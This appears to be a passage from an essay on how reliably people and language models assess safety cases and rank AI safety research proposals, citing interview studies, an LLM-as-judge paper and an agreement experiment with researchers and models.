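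Yet both reviewers thought the waste argument was the most compelling of the three. They agreed on this comparison even though their totals were far apart, which is mildly encouraging for comparisons that don't rely on totals. But there were only two reviewers, and Greenwell and colleagues used two to catch more fallacies, not to measure consistency.

Certifiers have more experience with this problem. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) draws on interviews with people who work with several standards. Users of Common Criteria, an international standard for computer product security, noticed differences between American and European practice, while users of DO-178C were much more positive about agreement between evaluators. One suggested reason is that evaluators who can inspect the code have less room for interpretation. If so, assessors should agree fairly well about whether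 the file-server software respects its ceiling, but much less well about whether human judges are reliable. However, these findings are interviewees' impressions rather than measured rates of agreement.

In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024), 19 practitioners described how they assess safety cases and similar arguments. They relied mostly on peer review, searches for defeaters and checklists, which they preferred to numerical methods, and they named subjectivity as one of the obstacles. Diemert and colleagues describe a published method that reports how many known defeaters a team has resolved, as in "eight out of ten". Each resolved defeater counts as a reason for more confidence, but the method doesn't define how much more, so two assessors could agree on the count and still disagree about what to do.

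AI reviewers could at least apply the same written criteria every time. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) turned established review criteria into formal rules and gave them to four language models, all now outdated. Most of the models reviewed safety cases fairly well, but some reviews contained invented details or were too general to help. The paper scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and a reviewer could score well on all three while still disagreeing with other reviewers.

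### How hard are the missing steps, and what else do they yield?

A critic could accept every comparison so far and still think that distance from a claim is the wrong thing to study. A chain missing only a proof that P ≠ NP, which mathematicians have sought for more than 50 years, would be harder to complete than one missing ten routine tests. Research also produces results that are not steps in any chain. Theorists derived many results from the Unique Games Conjecture while it was still unproved, and the people verifying Rust's standard library found missing safety notes rather than new memory bugs. A funder who backed only the chain closest to a safety claim might not have funded either line of work.

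Distance still matters to someone who has to decide now whether to rely on a system. An unsupported assumption gives that person no reassurance, whether it will take a week or a century to establish. Ranking by logical strength also gives some information about difficulty, because any work that established the stronger list of assumptions would establish the weaker one too. But most pairs of chains can't be ranked this way, and neither distance nor logical strength measures the side benefits of research. The objection is right for a funder, who needs to judge the difficulty and value of the work separately.

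Researchers don't make such judgements very consistently. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals that a Claude model had written. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. After the discussions, agreement reached 68% on the preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. For every other combination of confidence level and stage (before or after discussion), agreement was between 42% and 59%.

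They then kept 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher felt strongly confident and had given scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree on these pairs 77% of the time. Because they chose pairs where the choice looked clear, this figure would be too high for research proposals in general, and probably for whole research agendas.

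Lack of time may be part of the problem. Each researcher had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that people or models could form a considered opinion in that time.

Models haven't provided a way around the disagreement. The best one in the August 2026 test, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time, and the others were close enough to 50% that they may have been guessing. The others included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, when the two proposals answered different questions. When they answered the same question, models tended to favour the proposal that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to focus on that.
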